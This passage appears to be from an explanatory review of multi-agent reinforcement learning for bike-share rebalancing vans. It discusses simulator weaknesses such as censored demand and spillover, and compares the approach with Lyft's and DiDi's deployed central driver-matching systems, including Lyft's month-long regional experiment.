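Every van also needs current information about all the stations and other vans in its region. Li and colleagues consider this realistic because operators already track vans by GPS and communicate with them over mobile networks. But a central computer with this information could also choose the vans' actions. Value decomposition would still make that choice easier to compute, though the test provides little evidence of how vans would perform with only partial information.

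Finally, the ranking may depend on how the vans explore. Zhao, Hu and Li (2026) found that the choice of exploration noise can change which learning method does best in *RideGym*, a ride-sharing simulator based on real road networks. Li and colleagues don't report a similar check for their bike-sharing tests.

### What replayed trips leave out

Bike-share trip records leave out people who found a station empty and gave up. *Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes* (2020) explains that the records therefore understate demand whenever bikes run out. In AVD's simulator, a van gets no credit for serving people the real system turned away, because they aren't in the data.

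The low starting stocks partly avoid this problem. Li and colleagues create shortages that may not have existed on the recorded day, so the simulator includes many riders whom those shortages would affect. *Diffusion-aware Censored Gaussian Processes for Demand Modelling* (2025) takes a similar approach for New York bike hubs. It treats recorded demand as the true demand and then simulates shortages, because no data on the true demand exist. Simulating shortages lets researchers compare methods under the same conditions, but it doesn't show how many rentals vans would add on an ordinary day in London.

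When a station is empty, some real riders walk to another one nearby, which the 2025 study calls spillover. AVD's simulator counts these trips as lost, so it may overstate the benefit of bringing a bike to one particular station. The missing demand biases the estimate in the other direction, and the records don't show which error is larger.

Li and colleagues also don't say whether they tested the vans on days they hadn't used for training. If they used the same days, the networks could have learned where those particular riders would appear. An operator would need results from later days, because the vans would be serving trips that weren't in the training data.

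### Ride-hailing systems in live use

Li and colleagues report no live deployment of AVD. VDN and QMIX also appear to have no documented live deployment with a changing fleet. The closest real systems are in ride-hailing, where drivers log on and off throughout the day. These systems also score drivers separately, but a central computer chooses the joint action.

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Lyft introduced across its markets in 2021. The system estimates how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. All drivers share the same value function, so the system needs no slots or dummy agents. The estimate also accounts for drivers who log off early.

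The value of a trip is its fare plus the change in the driver's expected later earnings. Suppose a driver is in an area where expected later earnings are \$225, and a \$45 trip ends in an area where they are \$240. Ignoring discounting and cancellations, the trip is worth 45 + 240 − 225 = \$60 to that driver. Every few seconds, the computer selects the set of driver–rider pairs with the highest total value, with at most one driver for each rider.

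Chen and Peng describe this as approximating the whole system's value by a sum of drivers' values. But each driver's value comes from fares and positions, whereas VDN trains all utilities together on one team reward. The central matching also handles conflicts that drivers choosing separately can't. If two drivers prefer the same rider, it gives the trip to one and can send the other to a different rider.

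DiDi's system also uses central matching. *GenMatch* (2026) describes a deployed version that scores each possible driver–order pair separately and then finds the best overall assignment. The numbers of drivers and orders change between rounds, so the list of pairs changes too. The scores combine predicted business outcomes with a hand-written formula, so the system resembles VDN less than Lyft's does.

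Lyft tested its system on real riders and drivers for a month. It switched the new method on and off for whole regions at different times, rather than using it for half the riders and drivers, because each match affects which drivers are available to everyone else. The effects took two to three hours to stabilise, so each period had to be long. With the new method, ride requests without an available driver fell by 13% and rider cancellations fell by 3%. Lyft estimated the additional revenue at more than \$30 million a year.

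This experiment avoids the main weakness of replayed records, because real people could respond to the changes. It supports using per-driver values with a changing fleet. But it compared Lyft's new matching method with its old one, and both used central matching, so it doesn't test whether drivers could coordinate by each maximising a separate utility.
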